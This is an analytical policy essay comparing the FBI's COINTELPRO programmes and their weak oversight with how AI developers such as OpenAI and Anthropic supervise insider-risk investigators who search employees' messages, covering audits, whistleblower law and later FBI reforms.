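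Committee staff asked George Moore whether anyone had discussed the programmes' constitutionality or legal authority while they were running. "No, we never gave it a thought," he replied. The supervisor of the Black Nationalist programme was the only Bureau witness with doubts. He said in 1975 that he thought it was unconstitutional to prevent an organisation from growing, but there is no sign that he had raised this while he was handling proposals.

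Field offices also had a reason to keep proposing operations. When an office reported a good result, it or the agent involved often received a letter of commendation or an incentive award.

Officials shared information about the programmes on a need-to-know basis and kept the instructions out of the Bureau's manual. But training for intelligence agents included an hour on COINTELPRO, so most of them probably knew something about it. Officials kept the programmes more secret from outsiders, who were more likely to object, so an ordinary agent could easily have known more about COINTELPRO than the attorney general did.

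### Actions that avoided the label

Headquarters never precisely defined "counterintelligence" for field offices. Agents visited employers, spoke to relatives, contacted the police and interviewed group members both under COINTELPRO and in ordinary investigations. The supervisor of the Black Nationalist programme said that an action meant to "neutralize" someone belonged under COINTELPRO, while a primarily investigative action went to the investigative desks, even if it was disruptive. Whether an action needed special approval therefore depended on how the agent described his purpose.

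Headquarters sometimes told field offices to investigate a person more intensively and consider him as a COINTELPRO target, but it sent these instructions as investigative mail and kept no central file of them. The COINTELPRO file began with the field office's proposal, so anyone who read only that file would have thought the field office had picked the target itself.

A company could repeat this mistake without meaning to. An investigator could describe reading an engineer's messages as a security investigation, a personnel matter or routine IT work. If only security investigations need approval, people in a hurry will use one of the other labels. It would be safer to require approval for reading a named employee's messages, whatever the reason.

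### What the inspectors checked

The Bureau's inspectors checked efficiency rather than propriety. Mark Felt, who ran the Inspection Division from 1964 to 1971, agreed in his testimony that his job was to find out whether COINTELPRO was "being pursued effectively as opposed to whether it was proper". He knew of no instruction telling inspectors to look for violations of constitutional values.

The Church Committee also recorded that if Felt had found a hidden microphone aimed at Martin Luther King during an inspection, he would have asked only whether Hoover had approved it and whether agents had followed the procedures. Inspectors sometimes closed investigations because they were unproductive, but Felt could not recall them closing anything in COINTELPRO.

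This kind of inspection probably made the abuse worse. Moore said that a section with a programme "had to produce results" because the inspectors would look for them. One inspection report on the White Hate programme listed the defeat of a political candidate with Klan ties among the programme's accomplishments. The inspectors also helped hide illegal work. Agents kept memoranda about break-ins in special safes under a procedure called "Do Not File", and the Inspection Division reviewed them once a year before they were destroyed.

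Asking about legality did make a difference at the CIA, which stopped monitoring telephone calls to and from Latin America after its general counsel wrote that the intercepts were illegal. But CIA staff did not have to report doubtful activities to him. Nobody told him about a project in New York that opened people's mail for twenty years, so he could not advise the agency on it.

### What attorneys general knew

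The Bureau later argued that it had told its superiors about COINTELPRO. It gave the Church Committee every document it could find to support this. The table lists the main ones addressed to the executive branch.

| Date | Recipients | What the Bureau disclosed | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Attorney General William Rogers and an aide to President Eisenhower | A programme to disrupt the Communist Party with informants and anonymous mailings | None |
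| November 1958 | The Cabinet (briefing paper only) | The same programme, with forged party documents and 262 possible tax cases | None |
| January 1961 | Robert Kennedy and two other incoming officials | One paragraph on a "counterattack" in a five-page memorandum | None |
| September 1965 | Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach and an aide to President Johnson | Efforts to "disrupt" the Klan, with one mild example | Katzenbach praised the Bureau's informants |
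| December 1967 | Attorney General Ramsey Clark and his deputy | Ten pages on the Klan, including a line about "provoking scandal" | None |
| September 1969 | Attorney General John Mitchell and other Justice Department officials | Use of informants to split the Klan | None |

The Bureau had no documents showing that it had told any outsiders about its programmes against the Socialist Workers Party, Black Nationalist groups or the New Left. It also did not disclose the techniques most likely to hurt people. The 1965 letter gave a mild example, a tip to an insurance company about a kickback scheme, which an ordinary police force might also have sent.

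The Bureau treated silence as permission. It even read Katzenbach's 1965 reply as approval of the White Hate programme, although he had written only about informants and the Klan investigation. Open disapproval did not always stop the Bureau either. In 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered Hoover to end a list of people to detain in an emergency, but Hoover kept the list under a new name.

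Katzenbach testified that he had never heard of COINTELPRO while in office, and that it would have made no sense for the Bureau to ask him to approve such things. Clark said that he had either not read the 1967 memorandum or not read it carefully. According to the Church Committee's summary, Clark was too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, and Katzenbach thought that, politically, he could not have stopped it anyway.

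All of these witnesses had an interest in what they said, since the Bureau's officials wanted to show that the attorneys general had given them permission and the attorneys general wanted to deny it. Cartha DeLoach, a former senior FBI official, said he distinctly remembered briefing Clark on COINTELPRO in general terms, which Clark denied. DeLoach usually wrote a note of such briefings, but the Bureau could not produce one, so Clark's version looks more likely.

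Ignorance is a weaker excuse in King's case. Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King in October 1963 and asked for an evaluation after thirty days. The Bureau never delivered it and Kennedy did not insist on it, so agents later used the same approval to add more wiretaps. In late 1964, Katzenbach and a colleague learned that the Bureau was offering journalists recordings of King. They told President Johnson, but the committee found no evidence that anyone then did more to stop the campaign against King.

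Some officials preferred not to know. In 1961 CIA director Allen Dulles told Postmaster General J. Edward Day that he had something very secret to share. Day asked, "Do I have to know about it?" Dulles said no. Day explained that people who know a secret come under suspicion when it leaks. Not knowing was prudent for Day personally, but he was responsible for the mail the CIA was opening.

### A complaint that went in a circle

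In 1967 the FBI forged a letter from a secret Klan disciplinary committee. The letter dismissed the Klan's leader in North Carolina and suspended its national leader, Robert Shelton. Shelton complained to the Post Office and to the FBI, unaware that the FBI had written the letter. The FBI told him the complaint was outside its jurisdiction.

Agents then used his complaint as a pretext to ask postal officials what they planned to do. The Post Office had referred the matter to the Justice Department's Criminal Division, suggesting that it was an internal Klan quarrel, and neither office seems to have investigated. The Bureau did not tell either office that it had written the letter. When discovery seemed unlikely, the Bureau prepared a second letter, which it dropped only because it had thought of another plan.

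The Justice Department was supposed to supervise the Bureau, and in this case it had a victim's complaint. It still could not tell what had happened, because it would normally have relied on the Bureau to investigate. An employee who complains about a leak inquiry could face the same problem if the company sends the complaint to its security team.

### The review that worked from summaries

In January 1974 Attorney General William Saxbe asked Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, to study COINTELPRO. Petersen's committee included FBI agents as well as department lawyers. The lawyers saw the Bureau's summaries and only a sample of the originals.

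The lawyers could use a sample like that to check whether the summaries were accurate, but not to find files that nobody had summarised. The summaries covered only the COINTELPRO control file, so the lawyers could have checked every page of it without finding the actions against King that the Bureau had filed as investigation.

Petersen's committee twice asked the Bureau for documents showing that outsiders had known about COINTELPRO. Both times the Bureau said there were none, but it then found them as the report was about to go to press. Petersen later said the committee had been doing "a survey rather than conducting an investigation".

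The committee advised against opening a criminal investigation. It gave three reasons: the public had demanded action against violent groups, Hoover had personally approved every programme, and the interference with people's rights was "insubstantial". Hoover's approval is an odd reason not to investigate, since he was the person inside the Bureau best placed to stop the programmes.

The department's Civil Rights Division refused to endorse this advice, despite heavy pressure from senior officials. Its head, J. Stanley Pottinger, first heard of the report a week before its publication. His division briefly reviewed some of the material and found no basis for charging anyone, but he said that fuller facts about particular acts could change that judgement.

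The department also had a conflict of interest, because its lawyers worked with the Bureau every day and were defending it against lawsuits from COINTELPRO's victims. A company's legal department would have a similar conflict if it reviewed a leak inquiry while preparing to defend the company against the people dismissed as a result.

Petersen's confidential report concluded that many of the actions had exceeded the Bureau's authority, and it recommended that the Bureau start no similar programme without the attorney general's approval. Saxbe, the attorney general, did not issue an order to that effect. Better information would not have been enough without someone willing to act on it. In April 1976 the department finally announced a review in which its lawyers would read the original files in order to notify victims.

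### Who supervises a developer's investigators

The officials who supervised the FBI depended on it for their information, and nobody had the specific job of checking whether its actions were proper. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has either problem, because neither company appears to have published who its insider-risk team reports to, who can authorise a search of an employee's messages, or whether anyone reviews those searches afterwards.

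Both have board committees with "safety" in their titles. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee's job, when it became an independent board committee, as overseeing safety and security measures for developing and deploying models. The OpenAI Foundation now describes that job more broadly, as covering safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also described it broadly in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), but he was talking about issues raised by widely used AI systems.

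The broader wording could cover the insider-risk programme, and the three dismissed researchers evidently thought it was worth writing to OpenAI's safety bodies. But a committee responsible for security could easily ask only whether the company catches spies and leakers. That would repeat Felt's question about effectiveness, and a team might look better by that measure if it searched more people's messages.

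Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The committee also has some independence, because Delaware's conditions require at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*). But neither fact establishes whether the committee ever sees a list of the employees whose messages investigators have read.

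*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security. The chief executive and another officer normally decide whether the company's assessments of model risk are adequate. In some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, must also approve. Anthropic therefore already prevents management from making certain decisions alone, and it could write a similar rule for the most intrusive searches of staff.

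Anthropic also has a policy for employees reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. In 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way to ask questions informally. These are useful for someone worried about a model, but an employee who thought an investigator had read her messages without good reason would apparently need another route.

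| | The Bureau | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves action against a person | The division that wanted it, and often Hoover | Not published | Not published |
| Who reviews it afterwards | Inspectors, for efficiency | Not published | Not published |
| Senior body responsible for security | The attorney general | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and risk committee |

The companies may have good internal rules despite the blanks, since few employers publish theirs. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because it has to make so little public.

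A chief executive can dismiss the head of security, and so has more control than Attorney General Katzenbach, who believed he could not have stopped Hoover's Bureau. But a chief executive may be the person who most wants to find a leaker. Presidents and attorneys general sometimes wanted surveillance themselves, and asked the FBI for wiretaps without a substantial national security reason. Whoever reviews a company's searches should therefore be able to go to independent directors without the chief executive's permission.

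### Guidance on watching the investigators

Since 2012, US government agencies have had to follow minimum standards for insider-threat programmes, which President Obama issued that year. Agencies must consult their lawyers and their civil liberties and privacy officials. They must limit access to insider-threat records to staff who need them, and have procedures for checking that those staff use the records properly. The standards also provide for oversight reviews by officials whom the agency's head chooses.

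A private developer does not have to follow these standards when it monitors its ordinary staff, but they are a reasonable model. Their weakness, which COINTELPRO makes obvious, is that the senior official who runs the programme also sets up the checks on it. An agency could therefore meet the standards with reviewers who ask only what that official wants them to ask.

In its guide to insider threats, Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division recommends that employers watch privileged users, such as system administrators, more closely than other staff, and divide sensitive tasks so that nobody can complete one alone. The guide mainly addresses theft and sabotage, but an investigator who can search everyone's email is also a privileged user, so the same precautions make sense for her.

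The company's systems could automatically record every search, including the investigator's name, the employee's name, the stated reason and the messages opened. A reviewer outside the security team would choose which searches to examine and read the original records. She would need to ask whether each search should have happened, as well as whether someone had approved it.

Suppose investigators make 1,000 searches in a year and ten of them are improper. If the reviewer reads 300 chosen at random, she has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the security team chooses the 300, it can make sure she sees none. Automatic recording matters for the same reason, because investigators who fill in the log themselves can leave out a search by classifying it as something else.

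## How the abuses came to light, and what could expose them at a company

The officials who supervised the FBI knew something about COINTELPRO for years and did not stop it. Burglars, reporters, a judge and the Senate took just over five years to expose it. Anyone trying to expose a similar abuse at an AI developer would have fewer legal tools than those reporters had and would probably need an employee to start the process.

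### From the burglary to the Senate report

On 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into the FBI's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. They mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress. Both members gave their copies to the FBI. The Washington Post published a story, even though the attorney general had asked it not to.

One document was headed "COINTELPRO", a word unknown outside the Bureau. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, noticed it a year later and asked the Justice Department for documents explaining it. The department refused, so he sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. A judge ruled in his favour in September 1973.

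In December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied illegally on the antiwar movement. Five weeks later, the Senate voted to create the Church Committee.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary in Media | 8 March 1971 | |
| First newspaper story based on the files | 24 March 1971 | 16 days |
| Stern's request | March 1972 | 12 months |
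| Stern's lawsuit | January 1973 | 10 months |
| First COINTELPRO documents released to Stern | December 1973 | 10 months |
| Hersh's article | 22 December 1974 | 12 months |
| Senate vote | 27 January 1975 | 5 weeks |
| Church Committee's COINTELPRO study | April 1976 | 15 months |

The early steps would have been hard to replace. Stern could ask about COINTELPRO only because the burglary had revealed the word. If the burglars had relied only on the two members of Congress, the files would have gone back to the Bureau.

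Hersh's article was necessary in a looser sense, since another scandal might have had the same effect. The public had known about COINTELPRO for a year by then, and the Justice Department had published a report on it in November 1974, but neither had led the Senate to set up an inquiry. President Nixon's resignation and large Democratic gains in the 1974 elections had also made Congress more willing to investigate.

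It mattered which body investigated, because an inquiry limited to the CIA would have left the FBI's programmes unexamined. President Ford's own inquiry, the Rockefeller Commission, examined the CIA's activities inside the United States (Townley, 2018, *Spies, Civil Liberties, and the Senate*).

The Senate's Church Committee could demand documents and testimony, but it still struggled to find everything. The order closing the programmes had allowed agents to propose further actions in "exceptional circumstances", filed under individual cases. When the committee asked about such actions, the Bureau first reported none and then found two. The committee discovered a third, in which the Bureau had given newspapers information about a lawyer's political background four months after the programmes officially ended. Finding any others would have required searching all the Bureau's case files.

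Many agents knew about COINTELPRO, but none had told the public its name. That is a bad sign for exposing abuse at a company, where most of the remaining ways it could come to light begin with an employee.

### Which steps a company's critics could repeat

Employees could not use the Freedom of Information Act to demand records from a company, as Stern did from the FBI, because the act applies only to federal agencies. The nearest substitute is privacy law. California lets employees ask a large employer what personal information it holds about them, and EU law gives them a similar right. An engineer could ask for her own file, subject to exceptions for material such as legal advice, but not for her colleagues' files. Several employees could compare what they received, which might reveal that investigators had searched critics more often than other people.

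The burglary has no acceptable equivalent at an AI developer. A hacker who could steal the company's investigation files might also be able to steal its model weights, so the company is right to keep hackers out.

Employees can go to journalists, and publicity sometimes works quickly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little protection at the time, but OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

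Labour law is surprisingly well suited to complaints about staff monitoring. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union, and it can protect them when they talk to reporters. Two engineers who jointly protested about searches of their messages would have a decent claim to protection, because surveillance at work is plausibly a working condition. A warning about AI's danger to the public may not qualify, because it may not concern working conditions. The act excludes supervisors and managers, and it gives nobody a general right to publish trade secrets. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel proposed limits on intrusive electronic monitoring, but a successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

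A dismissed employee can sue and, through discovery, ask the court to make the company hand over evidence. That evidence could include search logs and investigators' messages that no reporter would otherwise see, and it could help settle disputes over why the employee was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

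Lawsuits are slow, though, and depend on someone already suspecting enough to sue. The Socialist Workers Party sued the government in 1973 and won $264,000 in 1986. A company may also be able to keep a case out of open court with an arbitration clause or a confidential settlement.

Criminal cases can also reveal how a company investigates its employees. The affidavit against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is one of the best public accounts of the company's methods. But the FBI wrote it to support a charge against him, not to examine whether OpenAI's searches were proper.

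Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which gives its staff additional protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, forbids companies from impeding people who want to contact it. Misuse of staff monitoring would rarely amount to shareholder fraud, but it might if executives told investors that employees could raise safety concerns freely while secretly searching their messages for those concerns. Enforcement has also weakened. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a note to companies from the law firm Debevoise, refers to reduced SEC and Justice Department activity and lower awards for whistleblowers.

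Congressional investigation, which finally exposed the Bureau, may be easier to use against AI companies from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and that lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about whistleblowers in October could not compel an answer, but a committee under Democratic control could subpoena the records of a leak inquiry.

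A committee still needs a reason to ask for those records in particular. Employees can apparently get Congress's attention. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a Semafor report that senators were working on an AI safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned. But Coxon was warning about extinction, and a story about improper email searches seems unlikely to move senators as fast.

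### Whistleblower law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI staff who report safety problems. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would add federal protection but is still a bill. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects whistleblowers in many industries. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* (2026), protection for people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act began in August 2026.

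| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI safety act | A breach of federal law connected with AI, a poor response to a substantial danger, or a security lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in many fields, including data protection |
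| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people at the company who can act | The employer, national or EU authorities, and in limited cases the public |
| Would abuse of staff monitoring qualify? | Rarely | Only if it broke a federal law and was connected with AI | Usually, if it broke data-protection law |

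SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far above the harm done by a manager who reads a critic's email. The law would more easily cover a company that misled the public about how well its model monitoring controlled catastrophic risks, because it forbids false statements about those risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the law also leaves many employees unprotected, because late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

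An older California law is more useful here because it protects employees in general when they report a suspected violation of almost any law. California also restricts when employers can ask to see employees' personal messages. Employers may ask in order to investigate misconduct, but can use what they find only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI asked the three safety researchers it later dismissed to unlock their phones. If a company kept messages from a search like that and used them in an unrelated dispute, an employee could reasonably report this as illegal.

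The federal bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a bill tracker updated in June. That month the bill's sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. There is no public sign that either version has become law.

If it passed, the bill could cover some abuses of monitoring. It covers violations of federal law committed during the "use of artificial intelligence", so an employee could argue that this includes an illegal search of chatbot conversations. But it would not cover a vindictive search that broke no law. The bill also specifically protects someone who reports that security is too weak to stop theft, but has no matching protection for someone who reports that security has become too intrusive.

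Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out three other gaps in the bill. It would not protect disclosure to the press or reports about breaches of state law, and it would leave out many outside evaluators, who work for their own organisation rather than the developer. These critics campaign for stronger protection, but the bill's text confirms all three gaps.

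*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other serious bills in Congress on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. SB 53 would therefore probably survive if any of them passed.

The EU's whistleblower rules fit abuse of staff monitoring best. They protect people who report breaches of data-protection law, which restricts how an employer may collect and reuse information about its staff. An investigator who searched a leak inquiry's files for details of a critic's private life would probably break that law. The AI Act's start date makes little difference here, because the 2019 directive already covered data protection. However, most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States.

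### The companies' own policies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers this abuse more clearly than any of the American laws. It lists misuse of personnel data as an example of misconduct, applies to contractors as well as employees, and provides an anonymous reporting line. Staff may also go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first.

The weakness in OpenAI's policy is who handles a report. Employees can complain to the security investigators, and the security team is one of several that may lead an investigation. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, which should stop investigators from examining themselves. But the investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and the policy does not require anyone outside the company to see the outcome.

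The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit, reviewed the policy in January. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, but notes that it gives no information about appeals and doesn't make clear how independent the compliance team is from executives. AIWI adds that OpenAI may have an appeals process and safeguards for the team's independence that the policy doesn't describe. It is also unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate. AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no policy.

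AIWI also cites research that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if 95 per cent of whistleblowers report internally, a share just above 90 per cent would mean that internal reporters suffer retaliation slightly less often than other whistleblowers.

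Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic promises internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy. Anthropic may also have unpublished rules that cover improper searches of staff.

These policies are real progress, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group asked developers to publish their policies.

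### Monitoring that guards its own secrets

Monitoring for leaks can make its own misuse harder to expose. Staff might reveal the misuse by talking to reporters, but a leak investigator may learn who has done so. Misusing most other company records does not create this problem. A manager who snoops in payroll files, for example, does not learn from them who has been talking to reporters.

Monitoring can discourage employees from exposing its abuse even when the company isn't attempting a cover-up. Suppose a company wants to stop staff from revealing model designs, and lists who could have leaked a story using a tool like the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly uses. An employee who discovers that investigators have been reading a critic's messages will know that the same tool could list her. OpenAI's policy also treats media leaks and the unauthorised use of "alternative communication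 channels" as misconduct. Both rules have good security reasons behind them, but an employee might break them by moving a conversation about the monitoring to a private app or telling a reporter about it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much fear of detection could matter. Suppose 20 people know about an improper search, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one tells falls to about 18 per cent. If an AI model also does most of the searching, so that only five people know, it falls to about 5 per cent.

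Colleagues do not decide independently, so the true figures could be higher or lower. One public resignation may encourage others, while shared loyalty can keep a whole department quiet, as it seems to have done at the Bureau. But the example shows why automation could make abuse harder to expose. When software does a search that once needed a team of readers, fewer people know about the search and could report it.

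### Whether a separate channel solves the problem

A company could reply that staff don't need the press to expose an abuse. It can forbid leaks to reporters while protecting reports to regulators, as OpenAI's policy does. This distinction is reasonable because a regulator can investigate a complaint without publishing a trade secret.

Keeping the two channels apart is harder in practice. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata of anonymous reports on its reporting line, but a company's ordinary security logs might record which work laptop visited the reporting site. An employee also has to see the evidence before she can report it, and her access leaves a record. When a regulator later asks the company about a particular search, its investigators could work out who knew about the search, as they would after a newspaper article. To keep the channels apart, the company would need to forbid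 its investigators from trying to identify who knew.

The regulator also needs the power to act. In the United States, an employer can often legally search its own systems even when its motive is bad. Even if the law protects an employee who reports such a search to California's attorney general, the search itself might not be illegal. This matters because lawful misuse is probably more common than illegal spying.

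COINTELPRO gives reason to doubt the reply, because neither the attorneys general nor the members of Congress who knew something about the programmes are on record as asking to know more. A confidential channel to the same people would have given them more facts, and perhaps a complaint that was harder to ignore, but only publicity put them under pressure to act. Regulators today might do better, because they have clearer duties and less reason to protect a private company than the Justice Department had to protect the Bureau.

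The EU offers a sensible compromise, which can protect someone who goes public after authorities have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes that reporting to them would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Gitau and colleagues want a similar protection in the federal bill. Without waiting for Congress, a developer could promise not to trace or punish an employee who tells a journalist about misuse of monitoring after the official channels have failed. The promise would need to exclude disclosures of model designs and other technical secrets. Some employees might still abuse it, and the company would have to accept a few embarrassing stories whose sources it could otherwise have traced.

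## Who audits the auditors

If a company appoints someone to review its investigators' searches, somebody must check that the reviewer does the work, and somebody else must check that person. A regulator who receives a complaint about an improper search could also mishandle it, just as the company could.

A chain of auditors can't be extended forever. Instead, several bodies can check each other, so that none has final authority. For example, a court can rule against the police, a legislature can change the court's powers, and voters can replace the legislators. Or the chain can end in a public body that has to explain its decisions openly, so that outsiders can judge them.

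Adding reviewers helps much less if they all rely on the same information. Suppose a company's investigators leave 60 per cent of their improper searches out of the log, and three reviewers each independently catch half of the improper searches they read about. Together they would miss 12.5 per cent of the logged improper searches, but 65 per cent of all improper searches (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.125). Even a hundred reviewers would miss the 60 per cent that were never logged. The attorneys general who supervised the FBI had this problem, because they knew mainly what the Bureau chose to tell them.

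### The American answer after 1976

After COINTELPRO was exposed, Congress and the Justice Department each added checks on the FBI. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines on when the FBI could open a domestic security case. For a full investigation, the guidelines required "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that a person or group was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law.

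In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide whether the government may wiretap suspected foreign agents in the United States. The Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates the department and reports to both its head and Congress, gained general authority over the FBI only in 2001.

| Check | Where its information comes from | Who can weaken it |
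|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Briefings and documents from the agencies | Congress |
| Attorney general's guidelines | The Bureau's case files | Any later attorney general |
| Surveillance court | Government applications and reports of errors | Congress |
| Inspector general | The Bureau's original records and staff | The president, who can dismiss the inspector |

The number of domestic security investigations fell from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976. Levi's guidelines took effect that April, so they cannot explain this drop. The Bureau was probably responding to exposure and the threat of new laws. But by September, with the guidelines in force, the number had fallen another 87 per cent to 626, which is good evidence that a written threshold can work.

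Levi issued the guidelines without Congress, so later attorneys general could loosen them the same way. William French Smith did so in 1983 and John Ashcroft in 2002. In 2008, Michael Mukasey let agents open "assessments", a preliminary kind of inquiry, without any particular factual basis for suspecting someone. A company's monitoring policy has the same weakness if the head of security can rewrite it.

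From 1979 to 2012 the surveillance court approved about 33,900 applications and refused 11, and critics often call it a rubber stamp. The number of refusals slightly understates the court's scrutiny, because the government often changes or withdraws an application when a judge objects. In 2013 the presiding judge told Congress that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24 per cent of cases over a three-month period.

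The more serious weakness is that the judges usually hear only from the government. They approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the inspector general, who could read the Bureau's files, found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

### The CISPES investigation

The Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador (CISPES) opposed American policy in Central America. In March 1983 the FBI opened a terrorism investigation into the group, relying heavily on an informant whose claims it had not properly checked. The Bureau labeled the case foreign counterintelligence, which let it use secret guidelines that were less strict than the domestic ones. Under COINTELPRO, agents had also avoided stricter rules by choosing a different label for a case.

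The investigation spread to 52 of the Bureau's 59 field offices and led to 178 related investigations. Agents found no terrorism, but they collected information on roughly 2,400 people and 1,300 groups, many of them churches, unions and student organisations.

The new checks worked, but slowly. Justice Department lawyers questioned whether the Bureau was investigating political activity, and the Bureau closed the case in June 1985. The public learned the extent of the investigation in January 1988, when campaigners published files obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The director disciplined six employees. In 1989 the Senate intelligence committee called the case "a serious failure in FBI management", though it did not find that political bias had driven the investigation.

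The investigation lasted 27 months, compared with nearly fifteen years for COINTELPRO, and the Senate committee found no similar campaign to disrupt the group. That is a large improvement. But the permanent committees did not prevent the investigation, and they published their findings four years after it ended.

### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. When one of those foreigners writes to an American, the government collects the American's side of the conversation too. FBI staff can then search the database for the American by name. A developer's logs pose a similar problem, because the company collects them to catch spies and dangerous models but can search them for anyone.

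In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court called the FBI's violations of its search rules "persistent and widespread". The FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. Its staff had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although Justice Department lawyers thought only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence. Another opinion, in 2023, described a search for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

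Most of these errors came from carelessness or misunderstanding the rules, not from a plan to harass people. The Bureau's software had included the foreign intelligence database in searches unless staff opted out. In 2021 the Bureau reversed that default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. It used about 3 million search terms about Americans in the year to November 2021. That number fell to 119,383 the following year, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned a single hacking investigation, which explains part of the first drop.

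Readers should also treat the last figure with some caution. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the Bureau's widespread improper searching had stopped, but that staff had used a filter to select particular people's messages without counting this as a search. A company that audits "searches" should therefore define the word to include any way of selecting a named person's messages.

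Congress extended Section 702 in April 2024 and required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. It also set the authority to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date is a weaker check than it appears, because collection the court has already approved can continue until that approval runs out, up to a year later.

### Did the reforms help the September 2001 hijackers?

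Some critics think the reforms went too far and left the Bureau too timid to stop the attacks of September 2001. Their best evidence concerns "the wall", a set of restrictions on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The Justice Department adopted written procedures for this sharing in 1995, partly to stop prosecutors from using the surveillance court to avoid the stricter requirements for an ordinary warrant.

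In August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who soon afterwards helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. A New York agent wanted criminal investigators to join the search, but headquarters told him they could not. He replied that "someday someone will die". That month, agents in Minneapolis wanted to search the belongings of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student later convicted of conspiring with al-Qaeda, but headquarters thought they lacked the evidence for a surveillance warrant.

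The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up, took the criticism seriously but concluded that the rules would have allowed criminal investigators to help look for Mihdhar, and that "everyone involved was confused about the rules". The agents also had reason to be nervous, because the government had admitted errors in about 75 surveillance applications and the court had barred an FBI supervisor from appearing before it.

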